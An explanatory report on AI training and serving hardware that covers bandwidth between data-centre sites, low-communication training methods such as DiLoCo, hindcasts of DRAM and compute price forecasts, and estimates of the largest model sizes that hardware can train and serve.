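The network inside each site has to carry the same gradients. If a 72-GPU rack holds one copy of the model, each GPU handles 28 gigabytes of gradients and sends about twice that much data to combine them with the gradients from other racks. This takes at least 0.3 seconds at Rubin's network speed, or 1.1 seconds at the GB200's. With a 5-second step, the GB200's network would be busy more than a fifth of the time.

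Gradient traffic depends on total parameters rather than active ones. A mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many total parameters therefore needs ten times the bandwidth, even if its arithmetic per token stays the same.

### Fast fibre between sites

Epoch applied this method to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run in the eastern United States. The run would use spare capacity at 23 gas power plants, each with a data centre beside it, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP over about 100 days. That is about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run when Epoch did the analysis in 2025.

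Epoch derived the step time from the largest batch that still trains efficiently. Processing more text per step means fewer synchronisations, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text adds little. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, Epoch estimated this limit at about 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. Synchronising within 5% of the step time would require 6,000 terabits a second per link, 30 times MAREA's capacity.

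Even so, Epoch estimated that the network would cost only $410 million, about $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, which excludes about $150 billion for GPU racks.

That total leaves out the optical transceivers. Each link would need about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits, with a transceiver at each end, so 23 links would need 345,000 transceivers. Every $1,000 on their price would add $345 million. At $5,000 each they would cost $1.7 billion, four times Epoch's whole network budget. But that is under 1% of the combined cost of the data centres and GPUs, so Epoch's conclusion still holds.

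The harder constraint may be inside each site. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an earlier Epoch AI study by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, looked at how fast data could move within and between GPUs. It estimated that a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2024 technology. Epoch's 10-gigawatt run is 2.5 times that size. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because the later one assumes developers have already solved coordination inside each data centre.

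Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also described a "latency wall" at around 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A training step can't begin until the previous one has finished, and within each step data has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. More chips can't remove these delays, so a large enough run would take longer than three months. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, would raise this limit if developers can train them without losing quality.

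### Synchronising rarely

Sites with slow links can't combine gradients at every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average the total changes to their weights and apply the average as one large update. With 100 steps between exchanges, they send about a hundredth as much data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo lost only a little quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges.

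The original method sends the whole update in one burst. Its successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends it one part of the model at a time while training continues. Streaming DiLoCo needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism when each number is cut to 4 bits. If that saving held for a trillion-parameter model, the 71 terabits a second in the example above would drop to about 0.7.

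It may be possible to compress updates that far without much harm. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that 5 bits per value and a link that worked in 98% of exchanges were enough. At 5 bits, a single wavelength of light could carry a trillion-parameter update in about 6 seconds, compared with 19 seconds at 16 bits. But these results come from a network of 22,000 parameters. A language model of 70 million parameters tolerated even 1 bit per value, though Reddy tested only the early part of its training.

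The largest tests by a major laboratory used Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, in which a central program combines updates without waiting for slow or broken sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, while conventional training needed 198.

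Its other advantage is that chip failures waste less time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could adapt to lost chips. They simulated the failures on far fewer real chips, and compared quality on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

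#### How much efficiency is lost

Rare synchronisation may still lower model quality, despite the near-equal benchmark scores. Epoch calculates from published DiLoCo experiments that going from one group of chips to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Benchmark averages can miss such a loss because they vary by a few tenths of a point between similar runs. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch estimates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as centralised training to reach the same quality. The penalty may shrink for larger models, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues argue, but their largest models are far smaller than frontier models.

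If the factor of 1.5 held at frontier scale, it would waste a third of the hardware. In Epoch's 10-gigawatt plan, that is $50 billion of GPU racks, more than a hundred times the $410 million estimate for the fibre network. A company that can lay its own fibre therefore has good reason to synchronise at every step, unless frequent failures would waste even more computing time. DiLoCo is most useful to developers who can't get fast links.

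#### Training over the internet

Some developers train models on computers connected over the internet, where a typical home upload speed is 60 megabits a second. Epoch calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over such connections without compression would take about 5,000 years.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers that exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. The computers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, then spent 7 minutes synchronising, or 16% of the total time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run with a model seven times as large, which they call the largest of its kind. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, a compression method introduced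 in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 numbers. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold compression. A participant uploads about 2 gigabytes per exchange, though it may have to download up to 37 gigabytes of other participants' updates. Each participant keeps most of what it doesn't send and adds it to later updates.

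Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6%. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in their data and training methods, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The comparison shows that the method can produce a working model of this size, but not how much compute the method wasted.

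At six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Epoch found that the compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs grew about 5-fold. At those rates, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch doubts the growth will last that long, mainly because it would be hard to recruit enough computers, and expects bandwidth to be a smaller problem.

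Reinforcement learning works better over slow links than pretraining does. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which many machines can do separately. They occasionally receive updated weights and send back text, which is much smaller than gradients. INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect project, spread this work over more than 800 machines. The machines that generated text did four times as much computation as those that trained the model. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, training needs less bandwidth between sites.

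### Why decode depends on latency

Latency is the delay before a message starts to arrive, and it doesn't shrink when a link gets wider. Training messages are usually large enough for bandwidth to matter more, but decode messages are small and frequent.

In the earlier example of eight H100s sharing a 70-billion-parameter model, a fixed delay of 10 microseconds per exchange added 1.6 milliseconds to each token. Each exchange for one user carries only about 16 kilobytes, which NVLink sends in 0.04 microseconds, so doubling the bandwidth would save only 3 microseconds per token.

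With about 275 users in a batch, each exchange carries 4.5 megabytes, and sending the data takes as long as the fixed delay. Operators who want the fastest possible reply for each user run smaller batches, so they need low latency more than other operators do.

Peng and colleagues tested their own low-latency interconnect design on a system of 64 accelerators. Compared with a common form of Ethernet, it cut communication delays between servers by more than half and made the language model DeepSeek R1 run 30–80% faster. It also raised bandwidth two- to fivefold, so the test doesn't show how much of the speedup came from lower latency. They say the design can cut interconnect costs by up to 80%, but it is their employer's product.

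Over long distances, the speed of light in fibre sets a minimum latency. A message between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 5 milliseconds each way. If the sites shared the work of every layer, the 160 exchanges per token would add at least 0.8 seconds. Giving each site half of the layers would reduce this to one round trip per token, or 10 milliseconds. That is still about half the time an H100 needs to read the model's 70 gigabytes of weights.

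## How well have past extrapolations of component costs held up?

Extrapolation has worked better for arithmetic than for memory. Extending the long-run DRAM trend from 2012 would have predicted a price of about one cent per gigabyte by mid-2025, but the price was nearly $3. Cotra's 2020 forecast of FLOP per dollar has so far been slightly too low. Researchers have tested the usual cost formulas on dozens of technologies and estimated how large an error to expect, which helps to show whether the DRAM miss was bad luck or a change in the trend.

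### Choosing between the formulas

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six formulas on yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, transistors and DRAM. Each series covers 10 to 39 years. The paper uses hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened.

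Two of the formulas were the time trend and the experience curve. A third, Goddard's law, ties cost to yearly rather than cumulative output, on the theory that bigger factories have lower costs per unit. The other three were an experience curve with a one-year lag, a formula combining cumulative output with time, and a formula combining cumulative output with yearly output.

The experience curve gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons. A model combining cumulative output and time fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison, which suggests it was fitting noise.

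The choice of formula mattered little. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The two leading formulas performed alike because they make the same forecast when output grows exponentially, as it did for nearly every product.

Errors also grew steadily the further ahead the forecasts looked. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

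### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the error. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks last in this model, so a price that jumps this year starts from the higher level next year. The forecast for τ years ahead adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. If the forecaster estimated the drift from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

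K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from estimating the drift from limited data, and it grows faster with the forecast horizon. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the historical record.

They tested this on 53 technologies, using six years of data for each forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way. This correlation multiplies the squared error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), where θ measures how much of one year's shock carries over to the next. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors and gives a multiplier of 1.9.

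More than 11 years out, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and formulas predicted.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did the same for experience curves, using 51 technologies. Let X be the growth in the logarithm of cumulative output in a given year, and σ the standard deviation of the shocks. The expected squared error is

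σ² × (τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²))

If output always grows at the same rate, the experience curve reduces to the time trend. It has an advantage only when output growth varies a lot, because a forecaster can then separate the effect of production from the effect of time. It also assumes that the forecaster knows future output, which in practice must also be predicted.

Both papers estimate the parameters for DRAM from 37 years of data. The drift is −0.45, a fall of 36% a year, which matches the long-run rate Bergal found in McCallum's prices. The experience curve has an exponent of −0.68, so the cost fell 38% with each doubling of cumulative output. K and σ are both 0.38, so in a typical year the price was about 1.5 times higher or lower than the trend implied. Of the 53 technologies, only DNA sequencing was more volatile. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies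 generally have noisier prices, but don't know why.

### Forecasting DRAM from 2012

The DRAM series comes from a database that Nagy and colleagues had assembled by early 2013, so the parameters are roughly what a forecaster could have estimated in 2012. According to the memory seller MemoryC (2017), an 8-gigabyte kit cost $30 to $40 in 2012, or about $4.40 per gigabyte. The time trend then gives this forecast for 2018:

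- The price falls to 4.40 × e^(−0.45 × 6) = $0.29 per gigabyte.
- With 36 yearly changes and correlated shocks, the standard error is 0.38 × √(1.9 × (6 + 6²/36)) = 1.39 in logarithms.
- The 95% range is 1.96 times that in each direction, a factor of 15, or $0.02 to about $4.50.

DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a list of dated retail prices kept at an American college, gives four prices for 2018, between $8.75 and $12.50. Their average, $10.25, is 35 times the forecast and far outside the forecast's range.

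Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) lists a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit on sale in July 2025, marked down from $119 to $90, or $2.80 per gigabyte. The sale price makes a good test because it predates the worst of the shortage.

The experience curve depends on cumulative output, which rose about 7-fold from 2012 to 2018 and 34-fold by 2025, assuming the growth rates used earlier for DRAM's learning rate. The error range uses the weaker correlation between shocks, 0.19, that Lafond and colleagues chose.

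| Price per gigabyte | 2018 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded retail price | $10.25 | $2.80 |
| Time trend, forecast | $0.29 | $0.013 |
| Time trend, 95% range | $0.02–4.50 | $0.0002–0.95 |
| Experience curve, forecast | $1.10 | $0.40 |
| Experience curve, 95% range | $0.13–10 | $0.02–10 |

The time trend was off by a factor of 35 in 2018 and about 220 in 2025, and the retail prices in both years fall outside its predicted range. Those prices are rough, but doubling the 2012 starting price would not bring either one within the range. Correcting for inflation would not either, since US consumer prices rose only about 40% from 2012 to 2025.

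Memory prices may have been at the top of a cycle in 2018. Gamers Nexus' *RAM Price Report* (2018) found in January of that year that DDR4 memory cost as much as when it first went on sale. By May 2019 the price on the DigiPen list had fallen to $5.30, but it was still above the upper limit for that year, about $3.70.

The experience curve did much better because DRAM output grew more slowly after 2012, but it still forecast prices 9 times too low in 2018 and 7 times too low in 2025. A forecaster in 2012 could not have known that output growth would slow, and assuming that past growth would continue would have given nearly the same forecast as the time trend.

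Even Bergal's slower rate for the years after 2010, a fall of 15% a year, would have put the 2025 price at $0.53, a fifth of the actual figure. The retail price fell only about 3% a year between 2012 and July 2025.

So bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasts unreliable in general. That can be true across 53 technologies even if forecasts for one of them are badly wrong. They also found that forecasts improve with longer records, as one would expect if trends were stable. But most of the DRAM record came from decades when memory cells were shrinking quickly, so a longer record would have made a forecaster more confident in the wrong rate.

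The shortage then drove prices up unexpectedly. By July 2026 the same 32-gigabyte kit cost $459, a fivefold rise in a year. Geerling (2025) reports in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* that a 64-gigabyte kit went from $209 to $650 within 2025.

The first of these jumps is more than five standard deviations from the trend, given a drift of −0.45 and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.38. This somewhat overstates how unusual the jump was, because it compares a sale price with a full price and because yearly DRAM data can hide short spikes.

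TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that average DRAM prices in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded even the highest scenario analysts had modelled. TechSpot reported on charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire showing that the price per unit of memory had returned to its 2007 level.

### Four well-known forecasts

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing speed and memory in the 2020s. He estimated that this would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions a second, and 100 terabytes of memory, assuming one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. He expected the speed and memory to arrive together because computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS.

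Moravec was nearly right about speed. According to Epoch AI, buyers of AI chips got about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar at the end of 2025. For $1,000, that comes to about 9 × 10^13 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is within about 10% of Moravec's figure, although an instruction is not exactly the same as a floating-point operation. His memory forecast was far too optimistic. In July 2025, $1,000 bought about 360 gigabytes of DRAM, less than 1/250 of what he said a brain would need. The old ratio of memory to speed no longer holds either. A GB300 has one megabyte of HBM for roughly every 9,000 million operations a second.

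In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human's memory holds about 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, and expected that much computer memory to cost $1,000 by around 2018, or $0.80 per gigabyte. At the 2018 retail prices above, $1,000 bought 80 to 114 gigabytes, 11 to 16 times less than he expected. Using retail prices at the peak of a cycle makes his forecast look worse, but the 16-gigabit chip, at about $3 per gigabyte in both 2016 and 2024, still cost nearly four times what he expected.

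Kurzweil took his date from the semiconductor industry's projections, so the error is largely the industry's. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what equipment makers and chipmakers needed to achieve each year, and its 2004 update projected the cost of a DRAM bit to 2018. Flamm describes the roadmap as a way of coordinating the industry as much as a forecast. It grew out of an American plan from the early 1990s to speed up manufacturing, and apparently helped bring about the two-year cycle. While companies kept to its schedule, the roadmap helped make its predictions come true.

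The schedule depended on improvements that could run out, such as the periodic switch to larger wafers. In 2005 Intel's head of manufacturing technology expected 450-millimetre wafers, with 2.25 times the area of the existing 300-millimetre ones, to arrive with the 22-nanometre generation. Intel reached that generation in 2012 without them, and the industry has not switched to larger wafers since around 2002. The group released its last official roadmap, which was incomplete, in 2012.

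In 2020, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, a forecast that is easier to meet because it covers a shorter period. At that rate, FLOP per dollar would have grown 2.1-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. In Epoch AI's series, it grew 2.5-fold. In mid-2024, however, the forecast would have looked too optimistic, because FLOP per dollar had been rising by only 6% a year, compared with the 32% Cotra assumed.

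| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998), arithmetic for $1,000 | 10^14 operations a second in the 2020s | 9 × 10^13 at the end of 2025 (16-bit) | About 10% too high |
| Moravec (1998), memory for $1,000 | 100 terabytes in the 2020s | 360 gigabytes in July 2025 | 280 times too high |
| Kurzweil (2005), from the industry roadmap, memory for $1,000 | 1.25 terabytes around 2018 | 80–114 gigabytes in 2018 | 11–16 times too high |
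| Cotra (2020), growth in FLOP per dollar | 2.1-fold from early 2023 to late 2025 | 2.5-fold | About 15% too low |

Four forecasts are too few for statistics, and people tend to remember forecasts that are famous or very wrong. But both memory forecasts missed in the same direction, and for the same reason as the 2012 hindcast. All three assumed that DRAM prices would keep falling at about their earlier rate.

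### How much of the gain came from shorter numbers

The arithmetic forecasts succeeded partly because AI developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones, and chipmakers added circuits for those formats. A trend in 32-bit speed would not have captured this change. The effect is easiest to see by comparing two Nvidia chips nine years apart.

According to Epoch AI, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, in 2025 dollars, and has roughly 200 times the total processing performance (TPP). That makes it about 37 times better value. But in 32-bit arithmetic the GB300 is only about 7.5 times as fast, at about 80 trillion operations a second compared with the P100's 10.6 trillion.

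Dividing each specification by the price shows how much each quantity grew per dollar spent on the chip:

| GB300 (2025) compared with P100 (2016) | Growth per chip | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance (TPP) | 200-fold | 37-fold |
| Memory capacity | 18-fold | 3.3-fold |
| NVLink bandwidth | 11-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 11-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 7.5-fold | 1.4-fold |

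A buyer who needed 32-bit arithmetic would get only 1.4-fold of the 37-fold gain. The other factor of about 27 depends on using shorter numbers. That factor overstates the effect of the formats themselves, because Nvidia could have built faster 32-bit circuits if AI customers had wanted them. All five rows use the same price, which includes Nvidia's profit margin, so a higher margin in 2025 would lower every figure in the last column by the same proportion.

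At Cotra's rate, nine years would have brought a 12-fold improvement. On these two chips, her assumption was too low by a factor of three for low-precision arithmetic and too high by a factor of about nine for 32-bit arithmetic. The accuracy of a FLOP-per-dollar forecast therefore depends on which precision is used to score it.

Shorter numbers also help memory, but much less than they help arithmetic. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes a quarter of the space of one stored in 32 bits, so the chip can read four times as many per second. Arithmetic gains more because the circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. An H100 does arithmetic 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, and Rubin about 135 times as fast.

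This source of growth is also limited. An 8-bit number can be shortened by half only three times before it reaches 1 bit, and models usually lose accuracy as their numbers get shorter. A forecaster who extends the low-precision trend of the past decade therefore assumes that developers will keep finding ways to use shorter numbers or that another improvement will take over when they can't. DRAM forecasters made a similar assumption when they extended a trend that depended on shrinking the memory cell.

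### Fitting a curve to HBM or interconnect prices

HBM would not have qualified for either of the random-walk studies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Lafond and colleagues built on the remaining group, and they warn that their data came from published studies of experience curves, which are more likely to cover products that follow one. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose from 2023 to 2025. The formulas' good average record therefore applies to technologies that were already getting cheaper, and it is not yet clear that HBM is one of them.

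The HBM record is also very short. When a forecaster estimates the size of the shocks from the same data as the drift, the expected squared error is multiplied by another factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. This factor is infinite when m is three, so three changes are too few for this kind of error estimate. HBM has about four, counting the 2027 price forecasts as data.

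If HBM prices were as volatile as DRAM prices, a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes would have a 95% range of at least a factor of 70 in either direction. With 36 changes, the range would be a factor of about 10. Even a perfect estimate of the drift would leave a factor of 10, because most of the remaining error comes from future shocks. Starting from the 2026 average of $13 per gigabyte and assuming no drift, a factor of 10 gives a 2031 range of $1.30 to $130. HBM prices may be even more volatile than DRAM prices, since TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 122% in 2027, about twice the size of a typical yearly shock to DRAM prices.

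A price forecast depends as much on its starting point as on its slope. Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through the whole price history, which treats a spike as temporary, while the random walk starts from the latest price and so treats a spike as permanent. In most years the two give similar forecasts. For DRAM in late 2026, the random walk would start from a contract price of $24 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 in 2024. The forecast would carry that eightfold gap into every later year, even though higher margins probably account for most of it. Prices and costs diverged unusually far in 2025 and 2026, and Lafond and colleagues note that price data distort experience curves whenever the two grow at different rates.

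Forecasting cost and margin separately would be better. A cost forecast can start from what makes a gigabyte cheaper to produce and how much further each of those improvements can go. For HBM, the possible improvements are denser DRAM, better stacking yields and more layers, and gains in density have become very slow. The margin depends on when new factories open, which nobody could have estimated from past prices. A forecast built this way may still be wrong, but engineers can check its assumptions. In 2012, the shape of DRAM capacitors gave much more warning than a price chart that the decline in DRAM prices was about to stall.

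Interconnect has even less data to fit a trend to, because its cost estimates include no yearly changes from which to calculate a drift. Dividing link speeds by the price of the whole chip, as in the comparison with the P100, gives a usable trend in bandwidth per dollar, but that trend depends on Nvidia's margins as well as the cost of the links.

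## How large a model can the hardware train and serve?

A model can't generate text faster than its chips can read its weights, so the demand for fast output limits its size. In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, calculated this limit for each generation of Nvidia hardware. For the racks he expected to be in wide use in 2026, it was 20 to 27 trillion total parameters. He combined the limits with guesses about training compute and forecast that the largest models would have about 10 trillion parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031.

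The arithmetic behind the limits is sound, though the limits depend heavily on how fast the model has to generate text. The forecasts are weaker. The largest model with published weights had 2.8 trillion parameters in 2026, and Nesov may have overestimated how much compute developers use for training.

### From reading speed to a size limit

A model that serves many users at once reads nearly all its weights at every step, even if it is a mixture-of-experts model. For example, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, its large model Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. If 200 users' tokens choose experts evenly and independently, only about 3% of the experts go unused in a step.

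Nesov starts from T, the time a chip needs to read one full stack of HBM. In a GB200, a stack holds 24 gigabytes and delivers 1 terabyte a second, so T is 24 milliseconds. All the stacks in a scale-up system work in parallel, so T is also the time to read the whole system's memory.

He assumes that weights fill half of the HBM and users' KV caches fill the other half. A model too large for one scale-up system runs as a pipeline of N systems, each of which holds some of the layers. To produce a token, a request passes through all N systems in turn:

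- Each system reads its weights, which takes T/2. Over the whole pipeline this adds up to N × T/2.
- The operator divides users into N groups, and at any moment each group is at a different system. A system stores caches for all the groups but reads only those of the group it is serving, which takes T/2 divided by N. Over the whole pipeline this adds up to T/2.

The time for one pass is therefore

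pass time = (N + 1) × T / 2

With three GB200 racks, a pass takes 48 milliseconds.

Nesov's target is 80 tokens a second for each user, or 12.5 milliseconds per token. He assumes speculative decoding, in which a small helper model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, it can take up to 37.5 milliseconds, so N + 1 can't exceed 75 milliseconds divided by T.

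Finally, he stores each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte. Since weights fill half the memory, the model can have one parameter for every byte of HBM in the pipeline:

maximum total parameters = N × bytes of HBM per system

The next table gives his results. The year is when he expects enough of each system to be installed, usually a year after its release. Kyber is Nvidia's planned rack for the Rubin Ultra chip, and Feynman is the generation after Rubin.

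| Scale-up system | Year | T (ms) | Largest N | HBM per system (TB) | Maximum total parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 GPUs | 2023 | 20 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| H200 server, 8 GPUs | 2024 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 24 | 2 | 13.8 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 36 | 1 | 20.7 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 13 | 4 | 20.7 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 2028 | 13 | 4 | 110 | 442 |
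| Feynman, 8 racks, first version | 2029 | 16 | 3 | 590 | 1,700 |
| Feynman, 8 racks, second version | 2030 | 14 | 4 | 740 | 2,900 |

### Why the GB300 does worse than the GB200

A GB300 has 50% more memory than a GB200 but the same memory bandwidth, so reading a full stack takes 36 milliseconds instead of 24. A pass through two GB300 racks would take 54 milliseconds, which is over the budget, so Nesov's rule allows only one.

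The reason is clearer if the rule is written in bytes. A pass reads all the model's weights, W, and an amount of cache equal to what one system stores, K. The systems take turns, so the reading happens at the bandwidth of a single system, B:

(W + K) / B ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

The limit doesn't depend on N, so adding racks to the pipeline doesn't raise it. GB200 and GB300 racks each read about 576 terabytes a second, or 21.6 terabytes in 37.5 milliseconds. Two GB200 racks use most of this to read 13.8 terabytes of weights and 6.9 of cache. A single GB300 rack uses the same amount to read 10.35 terabytes of weights and 10.35 of cache. The GB300's limit is lower only because the rule fills part of its extra memory with cache, which the chips have to read.

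An operator could avoid this by leaving a third of each GB300 stack empty. The rack would then work like a GB200 rack and could serve a model with 27 trillion parameters. The 20 trillion figure therefore comes from Nesov's rule of thumb for dividing memory between weights and cache, and the GB300 hardware can serve a model at least as large as the GB200 can.

The weights and cache still have to fit in memory, but an operator can add capacity by lengthening the pipeline. Bandwidth within a scale-up system is harder to add. It grows with the speed of each GPU's memory and the number of GPUs that NVLink can join, which is why it rose 20-fold from the H100 server to the GB200 rack.

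Higher HBM prices make each pipeline, and therefore each user's share of it, more expensive, but they don't directly change the largest model it can serve. Four Rubin racks hold 83 terabytes of HBM, which would cost about $1.1 million at the 2026 average of $13 per gigabyte and $2.5 million at $30.

Shorter HBM stacks, which buyers are adopting because of the shortage, wouldn't lower the limit either. With 8-layer stacks, T falls to 10 milliseconds on Rubin, and a pipeline of six racks can serve the same 83 trillion parameters as four racks with 12-layer stacks, though the operator needs 50% more GPUs to hold the model.

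### How firm the limits are

The limits are sensitive to the speed users expect. At 40 tokens a second instead of 80, a pass could take up to 75 milliseconds. Five GB200 racks could then form a pipeline, raising the limit from 27 to 69 trillion parameters. Without speculative decoding, a pass at 80 tokens a second would have to finish within 12.5 milliseconds. A GB200 rack can read 7.2 terabytes in that time, and if half of that were weights, the model could have about 7 trillion parameters. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 4 would halve each of these limits.

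Nesov ignores the time spent on arithmetic and on sending data between chips, so real systems would be slower. He suggests a model at the limit might reach 60 tokens a second.

His figure for Rubin leaves no room for such delays. He assumed 2.75 terabytes a second per stack, but at the lowered official bandwidth of 2.4, T rises to 15 milliseconds and a pass through four racks takes exactly 37.5 milliseconds. Any additional delay would cut the pipeline to three racks and the limit to 62 trillion parameters.

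The table also covers only Nvidia. Google connects its TPUs into much larger scale-up systems, and Nesov expected its Ironwood chips to serve models of about 30 trillion parameters by late 2026 or early 2027.

### The limit from training compute and data

Developers also need enough compute to train a large model well. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

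For a given amount of compute, there is a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Nesov takes 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model from Meta's report on Llama 3. In mixture-of-experts models, the best ratio rises with sparsity, which is his term for total parameters divided by active ones. He uses 120 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 8, and 240 at a sparsity of 30. If r is this ratio, then

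active parameters = √(training FLOP / 6r)

For 2026 he assumes that a leading developer pretrains on 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% of peak speed, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Dividing this by 6 × 120 and taking the square root gives 1.3 trillion active parameters. With a sparsity of 8, the model has about 10 trillion parameters in total and needs 160 trillion tokens of text.

He assumes that only about 200 trillion tokens of unique text and other data exist. When a model needs more, he splits the shortfall evenly between repeating the data and enlarging the model. His 2028 model, trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP, would ideally have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the available data. He therefore enlarges the model by a factor of 2.1, the square root of 4.5, to 7.9 trillion active parameters and trains it on the same data 2.1 times. At a sparsity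 of 30, it has 240 trillion parameters in total.

| Year | Pretraining FLOP | Active parameters (trillions) | Total parameters that training supports (trillions) | Serving limit (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 27 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 | 10 | 20–27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.8 | 30 | 83 |
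| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 22 | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 26 | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 48 | 1,400 | 2,900 or more |

On these figures, serving clearly limited model size only in 2024, when developers had enough compute to train a model of 4.2 trillion parameters but could not have served it at the target speed. From 2025 on, training compute is the limit.

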